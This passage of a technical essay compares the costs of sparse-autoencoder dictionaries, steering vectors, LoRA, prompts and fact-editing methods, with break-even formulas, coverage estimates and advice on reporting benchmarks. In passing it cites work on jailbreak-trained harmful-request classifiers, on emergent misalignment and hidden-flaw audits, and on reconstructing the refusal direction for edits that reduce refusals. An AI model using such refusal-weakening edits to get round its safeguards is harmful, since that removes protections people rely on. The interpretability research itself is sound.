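$$N^* = \frac{F}{h\,c_B - c_A}$$

The denominator is positive only if $h > c_A/c_B$. If coverage is lower, the failed attempts cost more than the successful ones save, so no number of edits recovers the setup cost.

In the invented example, $c_A$ is $10 and $c_B$ is $60, so coverage has to exceed one sixth. The engineer may sometimes see from the labels that a concept is missing and skip the attempt. If every miss were caught this way and cost nothing, the break-even point would be $F/[h(c_B - c_A)]$.

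| Coverage | Every miss costs $10 | Every miss is free |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 400 | 400 |
| 80% | 526 | 500 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 800 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 15% | Never | 2,667 |

The truth is probably nearer the middle column, because a poor latent can look fine until somebody reads the steered replies.

Costs that both methods share cancel out when the dictionary covers every edit, but not when some edits fail, because the engineer then pays for tuning and checking twice. The difference-in-means edit priced earlier cost about 41 cents with automatic checking, and only one cent of that was for writing examples and computing the vector. Using a latent saves that cent but not the other 40. The ratio $c_A/c_B$ is therefore about 0.97, so trying a dictionary first would save money only if it covered more than 97% of edits. ReFT-r1 costs about the same per edit, and in AxBench latents matched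 or beat it on at most about 36% of concepts.

### How much a dictionary covers

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so researchers can measure exact coverage only on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each artificial activation. They trained dictionaries with the same number of latents and checked whether each direction had a latent pointing the same way.

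When all the directions were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a closely related design, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic test, the most common directions appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four still explained about 71% of the variation in the data, so a dictionary can get a good reconstruction score while missing most of the directions.

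Real models probably don't arrange their concepts at random, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much Gemma Scope covers. The bias towards frequent concepts is more likely to carry over to real models, because it follows from the training objective. A concept that appears once in 300,000 tokens barely affects the average reconstruction error.

Standard scores for real dictionaries don't settle the matter either. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

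A larger dictionary could find more concepts, but size isn't the only obstacle. Templeton and colleagues expected that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A model with a finite number of weights can hold only so many concepts, so a big enough dictionary could in principle find them all. But the artificial dictionaries already had one latent for every direction, and most still missed nearly all the directions. The training objective also doesn't take into account which edits people want. Developers who need a baseball latent can't be sure that a larger dictionary will contain one, and they may get several latents for particular baseball teams instead.

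In a 2025 report of negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a concept that people did want and had chosen in advance, harmful requests. They trained classifiers to detect such requests from the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, and tested them on other datasets with unseen jailbreaks. A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training prompts well. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted those prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones.

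A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the raw activations, so the dictionary was missing some of the information. Smith and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the model may not represent harmful intent as one simple concept, or that the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might lose this test, because there was little reason to expect classifiers built from a few concepts to generalize better. The dictionary still falls short for someone who wants to use the concept of harmful intent.

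A builder who knows the subject of the edits can train on text about it. In tests on Gemma 2B with school and college textbooks, fine-tuning a general dictionary improved its reconstructions but hardly changed what its latents responded to. A small extra dictionary, trained to reproduce only what the general one had missed, preserved the model's predictions slightly less well but found rarer latents. People who didn't know which dictionary each latent came from rated the extra dictionary's latents more specific to the subject than those of a small dictionary trained directly on the textbooks. Each set of textbooks had only 1 to 10 million tokens, so this method may raise coverage in one field without much training text.

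A team can estimate $h$ by trying a sample of real requests on a released dictionary for a similar model. If 30 of 50 requests work, the estimated coverage is 60%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 74%. The break-even point in the invented example would then be about 770 edits, but could be from roughly 590 to 1,100.

### When the model changes

The builder of a dictionary has to recover the setup cost before the model changes too much. If people request $d$ edits a month and the dictionary lasts $L$ months, it breaks even only if $dL \ge N^*$. At 50 edits a month, the dictionary in the invented example needs eight months to break even. The small Gemma-2-2B dictionary needs 9,000 to 12,000 edits to break even with ReFT-r1, or 25 to 33 a day for a year.

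A new model trained from scratch needs a new dictionary, and Google DeepMind trained a second suite for Gemma 3. An existing dictionary works better after smaller changes. The most studied of these is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, which follows instructions. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B disturbed the chat version's predictions almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat version itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model (one that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right), except at the deepest layer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to study several later versions.

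A dictionary can carry over from one model to another without being accurate on either. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing activations with a base dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by a similarly large amount on both models, 0.863 on the base Gemma-2-2B and 0.886 on the chat version.

Average loss can also hide damage to the one direction an engineer needs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base dictionaries for Gemma with copies trained further on chat data. The two had similar effects on the model's loss, but the base dictionary reconstructed the direction for refusing requests with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat version. The study calls this difference slight, but by squared length the base dictionary missed about 26% of the direction and the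 chat dictionary about 4%. That gap could matter for an edit that makes a model refuse less often.

Chat training may also create concepts that a base dictionary can't contain. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) looks for them with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once. Some latents only seem new, because the sparsity penalty can shrink a latent's direction in the base model to zero even when the base model uses the concept. The study therefore checks how well each apparently new latent can reconstruct the base model's activations before counting it as specific to the chat model.

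Dictionaries also seem to survive moderate pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a method that keeps weights that are large and receive strong inputs. The original dictionaries worked only slightly worse than new ones trained on the pruned models. The effect depends on the pruning method. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the official dictionary for a Gemma 3 model left 1.1% of the variation in the original activations unexplained. That rose to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and to 7.7% when the pruning removed the smallest ones.

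Most of these tests measure reconstruction, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good steering. AxBench itself may have had a mismatch, since it steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope's only dictionaries for that model were trained on the base version.

There is less evidence on steering vectors. A vector is a direction in the same activations, so it should often still work after an update that leaves a dictionary accurate. An engineer can test this with little effort by adding the old vector to the new model and repeating the check.

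### Adding a refresh cost

After a model update, a team may be able to fine-tune its old dictionary instead of training a new one. Smith and colleagues suspected that their dictionaries did badly on harmful requests because the training text had no real chats. Training new dictionaries on chat data alone and fine-tuning the old ones on it helped about equally, closing roughly half the gap between the best single latent and the linear probe. They recommend fine-tuning because it is easier, but warn that their tests may have been too noisy to show small differences. If 100 million tokens of chat were enough, refreshing the small Gemma-2-2B dictionary would take a fortieth of its original computing, or about $2 to $3 at Potts's prices. Most labels may also stay valid after fine-tuning if the latents keep responding to the same things, as they did with the textbooks, but the dictionary will probably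 gain few new concepts.

Suppose a team makes $N$ edits, keeps them all in use, and then goes through $u$ updates. Each update costs $R$ to refresh the dictionary, plus $r_A$ or $r_B$ to get each existing edit working again. If the dictionary covers every edit, the break-even point becomes

$$N^* = \frac{F + uR}{(c_B - c_A) + u(r_B - r_A)}$$

The table applies this to the invented dictionary with two updates.

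| Work after each update | Break-even point |
|---|---:|
| None with either method | 400 |
| Train a new dictionary and redo every edit with both methods | 400 |
| Train a new dictionary and redo its edits; the vectors still work | 2,000 |
| Fine-tune the dictionary for $2,000; all edits still work | 480 |
| Fine-tune the dictionary for $2,000; redo only the vectors | 141 |

If every model update means redoing everything with both methods, the updates don't move the break-even point, because the setup and the batch of edits are each done three times over the three versions of the model. Updates put the dictionary at the greatest disadvantage when it has to be retrained but the vectors still work. A tester who counts the retraining of the dictionary should therefore also check whether the vectors need replacing.

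### An unknown number of edits

A team that doesn't know whether it will make enough edits to justify building a dictionary can use the ski-rental rule, which needs no forecast. The rule is named for the choice between renting skis each time and buying a pair without knowing how often you will ski. The team makes each edit with steering vectors until it has spent as much on them as the dictionary's setup would cost, then builds the dictionary when the next request arrives.

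This never costs more than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight. This assumes that the dictionary covers every edit and that $c_A < c_B$. Ignoring rounding, the spending reaches $F$ after $k = F/c_B$ edits. If $N \le k$, the team never builds and pays $Nc_B$, which is at most $F$. Building would have cost at least $F$, so the team made the best choice.

If $N > k$, the team pays $F$ for the vectors, $F$ for the dictionary and $c_A$ for each remaining edit. The best choice in hindsight was either to build at the start, for $F + Nc_A$, or never to build, for $Nc_B = F + (N-k)c_B$. Both are at least $F + (N-k)c_A$, so

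$$2F + (N-k)c_A \;\le\; 2\left[F + (N-k)c_A\right] \;\le\; 2 \times \text{best}$$

The team can improve the guarantee by counting only the extra $c_B - c_A$ that each vector costs, since a dictionary edit would have cost $c_A$ anyway. It then builds the dictionary at the break-even point and pays at most $2 - c_A/c_B$ times the best cost. In the invented example, this means building after 400 edits instead of 333, and the limit is 1.83 times the best cost.

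| Edits requested | Vectors only | Build at the start | Build after 400 | Compared with best |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $6,000 | $21,000 | $6,000 | 1.00 |
| 401 | $24,060 | $24,010 | $44,010 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 1.67 |
| 5,000 | $300,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 | 1.29 |

If dictionary edits cost nothing, no fixed rule for when to build the dictionary can guarantee a total cost below twice the lowest possible with hindsight. A team that builds after spending $x$ spends $x + F$ in total if the requests then stop, which is at least twice the smaller of $x$ and $F$.

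The guarantee holds whatever ends the demand, including the arrival of a new model. If nothing carries over to the new model, the team can start counting again from zero. While waiting, the team also collects real requests, which it can use to estimate coverage before it spends anything on a dictionary. If coverage is incomplete, the team should wait until the higher break-even point calculated above.

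A forecast can do better than the rule, but an average isn't enough. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will want 50 edits and a 20% chance that they will want 3,000. Waiting for 400 edits before building costs $16,400 on average, because the team usually never has to build. Building at once costs more, $26,400 on average, even though the expected number of edits is 640, well above 400. The best plan is to build when the 51st request arrives, which costs $12,900 on average. The forecast makes this plan possible because it shows that a 51st request means demand will reach 3,000.

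Acting on a forecast weakens the guarantee. If a team expects high demand and builds after spending half of $F$, its total cost is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right (again treating dictionary edits as free). If requests stop just after it builds, its total cost is three times the lowest possible.

### Charging other uses for the dictionary

People may also use a dictionary to detect concepts, discover unexpected ones or audit a model for hidden problems. We then have to decide how much of the setup cost to assign to editing. Suppose $18,000 of the invented setup cost goes to training, which all uses share, and $2,000 to labels that only editing needs.

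| What editing pays for | Charge | Break-even point |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole setup | $20,000 | 400 |
| Only the extra cost of editing | $2,000 | 40 |
| The extra cost and a third of the training | $8,000 | 160 |

A comparison should charge editing the whole setup cost if nobody would train the dictionary for any other purpose. If another team will train it anyway, the editors are adopters, and the comparison should charge them only the extra cost. But if every user assumes that another will train it, nobody pays the $18,000.

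A cost share is useful for dividing a bill but can mislead a team deciding whether to build. Suppose the dictionary would save $7,000 on editing and be worth $5,000 for detection and $10,000 for auditing. The total is $22,000, so the dictionary is worth building for $20,000. But editing wouldn't cover its $8,000 share, and if the editors withdrew, the other two uses would be worth only $15,000, less than the $18,000 for training. The decision should rest on the total value, with each use valued by how much it improves on the best alternative.

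By that standard, detecting harmful requests added nothing to the value of DeepMind's dictionaries, because linear probes detected them better without a dictionary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from 113 detection tasks.

The dictionary did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found such flaws about as well using simple methods without a dictionary. Checking data does have one advantage over editing a model. Because the flaws are in the data, a dictionary for an older model can still help find them after the team moves to a new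 one.

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize research on dictionaries, citing several failures on practical tasks in addition to their own. They thought it might be worth giving up some quality to reduce the "major up front cost" of training. One commenter on the post accepted that dictionaries could suggest hypotheses, but doubted that they did so better than "techniques that don't require paying a large up-front cost".

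Tom McGrath, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, replied to the post that unsupervised learning is "the only way to actually learn something new". Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, agreed that finding unknown problems remained promising, but said that the original hopes for dictionaries had been much larger. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) develop McGrath's argument in *Position*. They point out that dictionaries failed at tasks such as steering, where a person names the concept at the start, and succeeded at tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as working out what makes people click on a headline. That is a good reason to value discovery separately, but it doesn't support using a dictionary for edits that people can already describe.

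Marks put only about 35% of the value of interpretability on finding unexpected problems, and saw more value in cases where no data isolates the concept. One example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies too much on gender. With a dictionary, an engineer can switch off the latents for gender without labelled examples. For an edit like this, the other method's cost $c_B$ could be very high, which would sharply lower the break-even point. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well in that case, and another commenter expected that people could usually create the missing data with enough effort.

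There are also less expensive ways to discover concepts and audit models. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in a game where researchers audited a model for a hidden flaw. McGrath's company has since studied a way to avoid training a dictionary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, find that a model's own neurons are sparse and that people can describe them concisely. If that holds widely, a team could look for unexpected concepts without paying to train a dictionary, although it would still have to pay for descriptions of the neurons.

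A builder should also be careful about counting on research teams to share the cost of building a dictionary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a move by DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular safety problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. That work includes investigating why models misbehave, so demand for auditing may well grow, but a dictionary will have to compete with other auditing tools.

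## Running and reporting a full comparison

A tester can make almost any method appear to have the lowest cost by deciding which edits to test, whose costs to count or what quality to require after seeing some results. In a full comparison, the tester makes these decisions before measuring costs. In the invented case below, a team chooses between four methods and measures every cost in GPU-hours.

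| Method | Setup | Each edit | Each 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictionary | 400 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Steering vector | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The difference-in-means edit discussed earlier needed only about ten minutes of GPU time, so this case favors the dictionary more than many real cases would.

### The steps in order

1. Fix the edits and the payer. The team collects 50 requests from users before anyone looks at a dictionary's labels. It has no dictionary yet and will pay for everything itself.
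2. Set the quality bar. An edit passes if at least 80% of replies to new prompts show the wanted change and still answer the question, and if scores on general tests fall by no more than two points.
3. Give every method the same tuning budget. Each gets 20 GPU-hours on a separate set of practice edits, enough for about 6 attempts with LoRA, 20 with steering vectors or 100 with a dictionary.
4. Log the setup, per-edit and running costs separately. Use the same hardware and software for every method, and include failed attempts.
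5. Plot each method's total cost against the number of edits.
6. Vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the recommendation changes.
7. Publish the raw figures.

The team tries the dictionary edits on a released dictionary for a similar model. The tuning budget adds 20 GPU-hours to every method, which doesn't affect the break-even points, so the totals below leave it out.

The quality bar needs to cover side effects as well as the wanted change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models using SteerScope, a benchmark that measures eleven side effects on abilities such as mathematics and on behaviour such as refusals. Some steering methods expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but every one that did also had more side effects on average. One of these, A-PSR (the all-layer version of the method in *Steer Like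 the LLM*), raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

The test prompts should also resemble the queries users will send. When Yang and colleagues tested the smaller model in four languages other than English, the answers still expressed the concept about as strongly with most methods. But for 11 of the 13 methods they list, steering reduced the relevance of the answers more than it had in English.

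Quality can also depend on how many edits the model already contains. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Llama-3-8B one after another. MEMIT's average score was 0.98 after one edit, 0.69 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred. Sequential editing is a hard test for MEMIT, which is meant for large batches. Still, a cost curve for MEMIT used this way should stop well before 100 edits, because by then its edits are no longer usable.

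### Totals for 50, 800 and 5,000 edits

If all four methods can reach the quality bar and the dictionary has a usable latent for every edit, the dictionary breaks even with LoRA at $400/(3.0-0.2) \approx 143$ edits and with steering vectors at $400/(1.0-0.2) = 500$ edits.

But suppose the dictionary works for only 30 of the 50 requests. If the team falls back on a steering vector after each failure, the break-even point with steering vectors becomes

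$$\frac{400}{0.6 \times 1.0 - 0.2} = 1{,}000 \text{ edits}$$

If the model then changes once and the team has to train a whole new dictionary, the setup cost doubles and the break-even point rises to 2,000 edits. This assumes the edits made before the change still work with both methods.

For prompts, the number of queries matters most. If each edit serves $q$ thousand queries, a prompt costs the same as a steering vector when $0.1 + 0.05q = 1.0$, or $q = 18$. Below 18,000 queries per edit, the prompt is cheaper.

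| Method | 50 edits | 800 edits | 5,000 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictionary, full coverage | 410 | 560 | 1,400 |
| Dictionary, 60% coverage | 430 | 880 | 3,400 |
| Dictionary, 60% coverage, one rebuild | 830 | 1,280 | 3,800 |
| Steering vectors | 50 | 800 | 5,000 |
| LoRA | 150 | 2,400 | 15,000 |
| Prompts, 10,000 queries per edit | 30 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Prompts, 30,000 queries per edit | 80 | 1,280 | 8,000 |

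For 50 edits, the team should use steering vectors for any edit that will serve more than 18,000 queries and prompts for the rest. Better dictionary coverage can't change this, because the dictionary requires 400 GPU-hours before its first edit.

For 800 heavily used edits, the dictionary takes 240 fewer GPU-hours than steering vectors at full coverage, but 80 more at 60% coverage. The two methods take the same number of GPU-hours at 70%. If the team expects a rebuild, steering vectors take fewer GPU-hours even at full coverage.

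For 5,000 edits, the dictionary is cheaper than steering vectors in every row, and with one rebuild it would break even at 36% coverage. Prompts are closest to the dictionary in cost. They are cheaper below 3,600 queries per edit if the dictionary has full coverage, and below about 13,000 if it has 60% coverage and needs a rebuild.

Who supplies the compute matters as much as the number of edits. If the team could download a suitable dictionary, it would need 30 GPU-hours for 50 edits at 60% coverage, compared with 50 GPU-hours for steering vectors.

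### Varying the inputs

Extra measurement is most useful for the 800-edit decision, because the totals are close. The 30 successes in 50 requests gave a coverage range of 46% to 74%, so the break-even point could be between about 750 and 1,500 edits. That coverage range includes 70%, so 50 requests are too few to settle the choice. If the team tried 200 requests and 120 worked, the range would narrow to 53% to 67%, and steering vectors would be the better choice. The 150 extra attempts would take 30 GPU-hours, less than the 80 the team would waste by building the dictionary if coverage is really 60%.

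The comparison should also test how much setup the dictionary needs. If half as much training gave an equally good dictionary, 800 edits at 60% coverage would take 680 GPU-hours, and the dictionary would need the least compute. A saving of that size is possible, since Gupta and colleagues cut MEMIT's default setup by more than 99%.

People's time could matter more than either. At $2 per GPU-hour and $50 an hour for a person, ten minutes spent reading replies costs as much as 4.2 GPU-hours. Including this time raises the cost per attempt to about 4.4 GPU-hours for the dictionary and about 5.2 for the steering vector. The dictionary would then need coverage above about 85% to ever break even, because each failure also wastes the reading time.

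The team can also mix methods. Suppose 400 of the 800 edits serve 1,000 queries each and the other 400 serve 100,000 each. Using prompts for the lightly used edits would take 60 GPU-hours and using steering vectors for the rest would take 400, for a total of 460. A dictionary with full coverage would take 560 GPU-hours for all 800 edits, or 540 if the team used it only for the heavily used edits and used prompts for the others.

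Some inputs, such as how much each side effect counts, are matters of judgement. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues gave all eleven side effects equal weight, then repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of these sets, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. With weights concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A team could vary its own quality bar in the same way.

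### How far published benchmarks go

No steering or editing benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to report all three costs and show the total over a range of edits. Wu and colleagues' AxBench leaderboard has no cost column, and none of SteerScope's 15 metrics is a computing cost. SteerScope does measure how much of each method's effect remains with 6 to 72 training examples instead of 144, which helps estimate one part of the per-edit cost. But it uses a downloaded dictionary and a pretrained hypernetwork without counting the cost of either. Yang and colleagues also limited full fine-tuning to 20 of the 500 concepts "for compute reasons", so cost affected what they could test even though they did not report it.

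*SteeringSafety* (2025) estimates one to three GPU-hours per experiment and 280 to 840 for the whole benchmark. Each figure combines making a steering direction, selecting its settings and evaluating it, so readers can't separate the GPU time spent on the edit from the time spent on the test.

In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the time per edit and the slowdown per query separately, and tested quality after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after a full dataset. Methods that change the weights generally took longer per edit but didn't slow the model down, while methods that add facts to the prompt allowed quicker edits but slowed queries. The measurements leave out setup, such as training MEND's hypernetwork or computing the statistics that MEMIT needs. They also tested a simple system that looks up a relevant fact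 and puts it in the prompt. Its answers were better on average than those of every weight editor they tested, so a comparison of fact editors should include a similar system.

Some papers that introduce a single method report costs in more detail than the benchmarks do. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) lists the work done once per body of text, once per topic and once per token, but leaves out training the dictionary.

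*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) comes closest to a full account for fact editors. The method first estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, then penalizes changes to the sensitive ones. Its main rival is AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that is designed to keep each edit away from directions the model uses for existing knowledge.

| Method | Preparation | 100 edits |
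|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 648 minutes | 195.7 seconds |
| FisherEdit | 17.7 minutes | 213.0 seconds |

The paper gives a combined total only for 1,000 edits, but readers can calculate totals for other numbers of edits because the two phases are separate. AlphaEdit saves about 0.17 seconds per edit, so it would make up for its longer preparation after roughly 219,000 edits. Someone who already has AlphaEdit's statistics saves time from the first edit.

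However, most of those 648 minutes may be unnecessary. The preparation builds AlphaEdit's projection, and in the FisherEdit paper's tests on Llama-3-8B, switching the projection off barely changed the three editing scores over most of the range of settings tried. AlphaEdit without the projection would therefore be a fairer baseline for speed, provided the model also kept its general abilities.

Eskandar and colleagues separate the phases too, but report a combined time for only one number of edits, 600. Their own method, LOKI, needs no preparation and took 17.6 seconds per edit on an H200 GPU. With preparation included, MEMIT took 1.38 times as long as LOKI if they counted only the five layers that MEMIT edits, and 9.10 times as long if they counted all 32. The larger ratio includes preparation for 27 layers that MEMIT never changes.

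Both ratios imply that a MEMIT edit takes about 11 seconds. At that speed, MEMIT would catch up with LOKI after about 1,200 edits, although its quality had collapsed long before then. The ratios for the older A100 GPU seem to combine A100 preparation times with H200 edit times, which would exaggerate LOKI's advantage.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) is an example of showing a whole range. It plots the gain from steering AI agents against the cost, and separately against the number of interventions allowed. Unlike a single total, these plots show that the paper's method beats the best score of any earlier one at less than a third of the cost, and that one intervention gives at least 70% of the best gain for every method that helps at all.

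### Common errors and their signs

A reader can often spot a misleading comparison from the way a paper describes its costs.

| Error | Sign in the paper |
|---|---|
| Counting setup for one method only | A chart of time per edit, with training or statistics mentioned only in a caption or appendix |
| An inflated default setup | A setup figure taken from a library's default, with no smaller setup tested |
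| Concepts from the dictionary's own labels | A concept list from Gemma Scope or a similar suite, with no figure for coverage |
| Tuning one method only | A settings search for the new method, and published defaults for its rivals |
| Leaving out the running cost | Words such as "lightweight" or "training-free", with no time per query |
| One number of edits | A single total or speed-up, with no way to separate setup from per-edit cost |
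| A free teacher model | A larger model that writes examples or prompts in the methods section but is missing from the cost table |

These omissions don't always favour the authors' own method. Eskandar and colleagues left the preparation time for MEMIT and AlphaEdit out of their main timing chart, which made these rival methods look faster, and they note this in the caption.

Counting only part of a setup can mislead as much as leaving it out. Chatzoudis and colleagues put the training of a dictionary for an image model at 0.014 billion operations per image when the activations are already stored. Producing those activations requires a pass through the image encoder, which takes 8.7 billion operations. In their comparison that includes this step, training the dictionary still takes less than a third as much computing per image as LoRA. In *FineSteer* (2026), the training times for four steering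 methods range from 70 to 8,951 seconds, but the quickest method trains only the part that decides when to steer and uses a steering vector supplied in advance.

Uneven tuning is harder to see. On two of their three datasets, Eskandar and colleagues tuned LOKI's settings separately for each model but took most of the competing methods' settings from earlier work. SteerScope has the same imbalance as AxBench. It tries many strengths for most steering methods but only one instruction per concept for prompting.

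Some papers report running costs in a form that can't be added up. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods with ticks and crosses, and gives ordinary steering a cross for "zero inference overhead". The cross is correct, but it could stand for a slowdown of 1% or 50%. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses formulas for how the work grows with model size, which are useful for comparing designs but don't give a number of hours.

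A speed-up measured at one number of edits may not hold at another. *MetaKE* (2026) reports times for batches of 100 edits, and *EvoEdit* (2025) reports times for a sequence of 500. Even if both are accurate, a team with 20 edits can't tell from either result how long the whole job would take.

Methods on either side of the comparison can use a teacher model. In SteerScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes both the training examples and the prompts for the prompting baseline. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to break news events into simple facts, but only for the methods that change weights, since the others could use the original text. Leaving out the GPT-4o calls makes the weight-changing methods look cheaper than they are.

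### A table for authors to fill in

Authors could report most of what a reader needs in a table like this one, with a column for each method. The entries come from the invented case.

| Entry | Dictionary | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and what they already have | One team, no dictionary | Same |
| Source of the edits | 50 user requests, fixed before any search | Same |
| Quality bar | 80% of replies pass; general scores fall by at most 2 points | Same |
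| Edits that reached it | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Tuning budget | 20 GPU-hours | 20 GPU-hours |
| Setup | 400 GPU-hours | None |
| Smallest setup tested | 400 GPU-hours | Not applicable |
| Each attempt | 0.2 GPU-hours | 1.0 GPU-hour |
| Each 1,000 queries | No measurable cost | No measurable cost |
| Other models and people's time | None | None; the edited model wrote the examples |
| Break-even point | 1,000 edits (range 750 to 1,500) | Baseline |

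The seventh row shows that nobody has tried a smaller dictionary, so the break-even point could be too high.

Authors should also publish a file with one row per attempt, giving the edit, the method, the settings tried, the score, the time and the type of GPU. A reader with a stricter quality threshold could then recalculate the coverage, and one who already has a dictionary could leave its setup out of the total.
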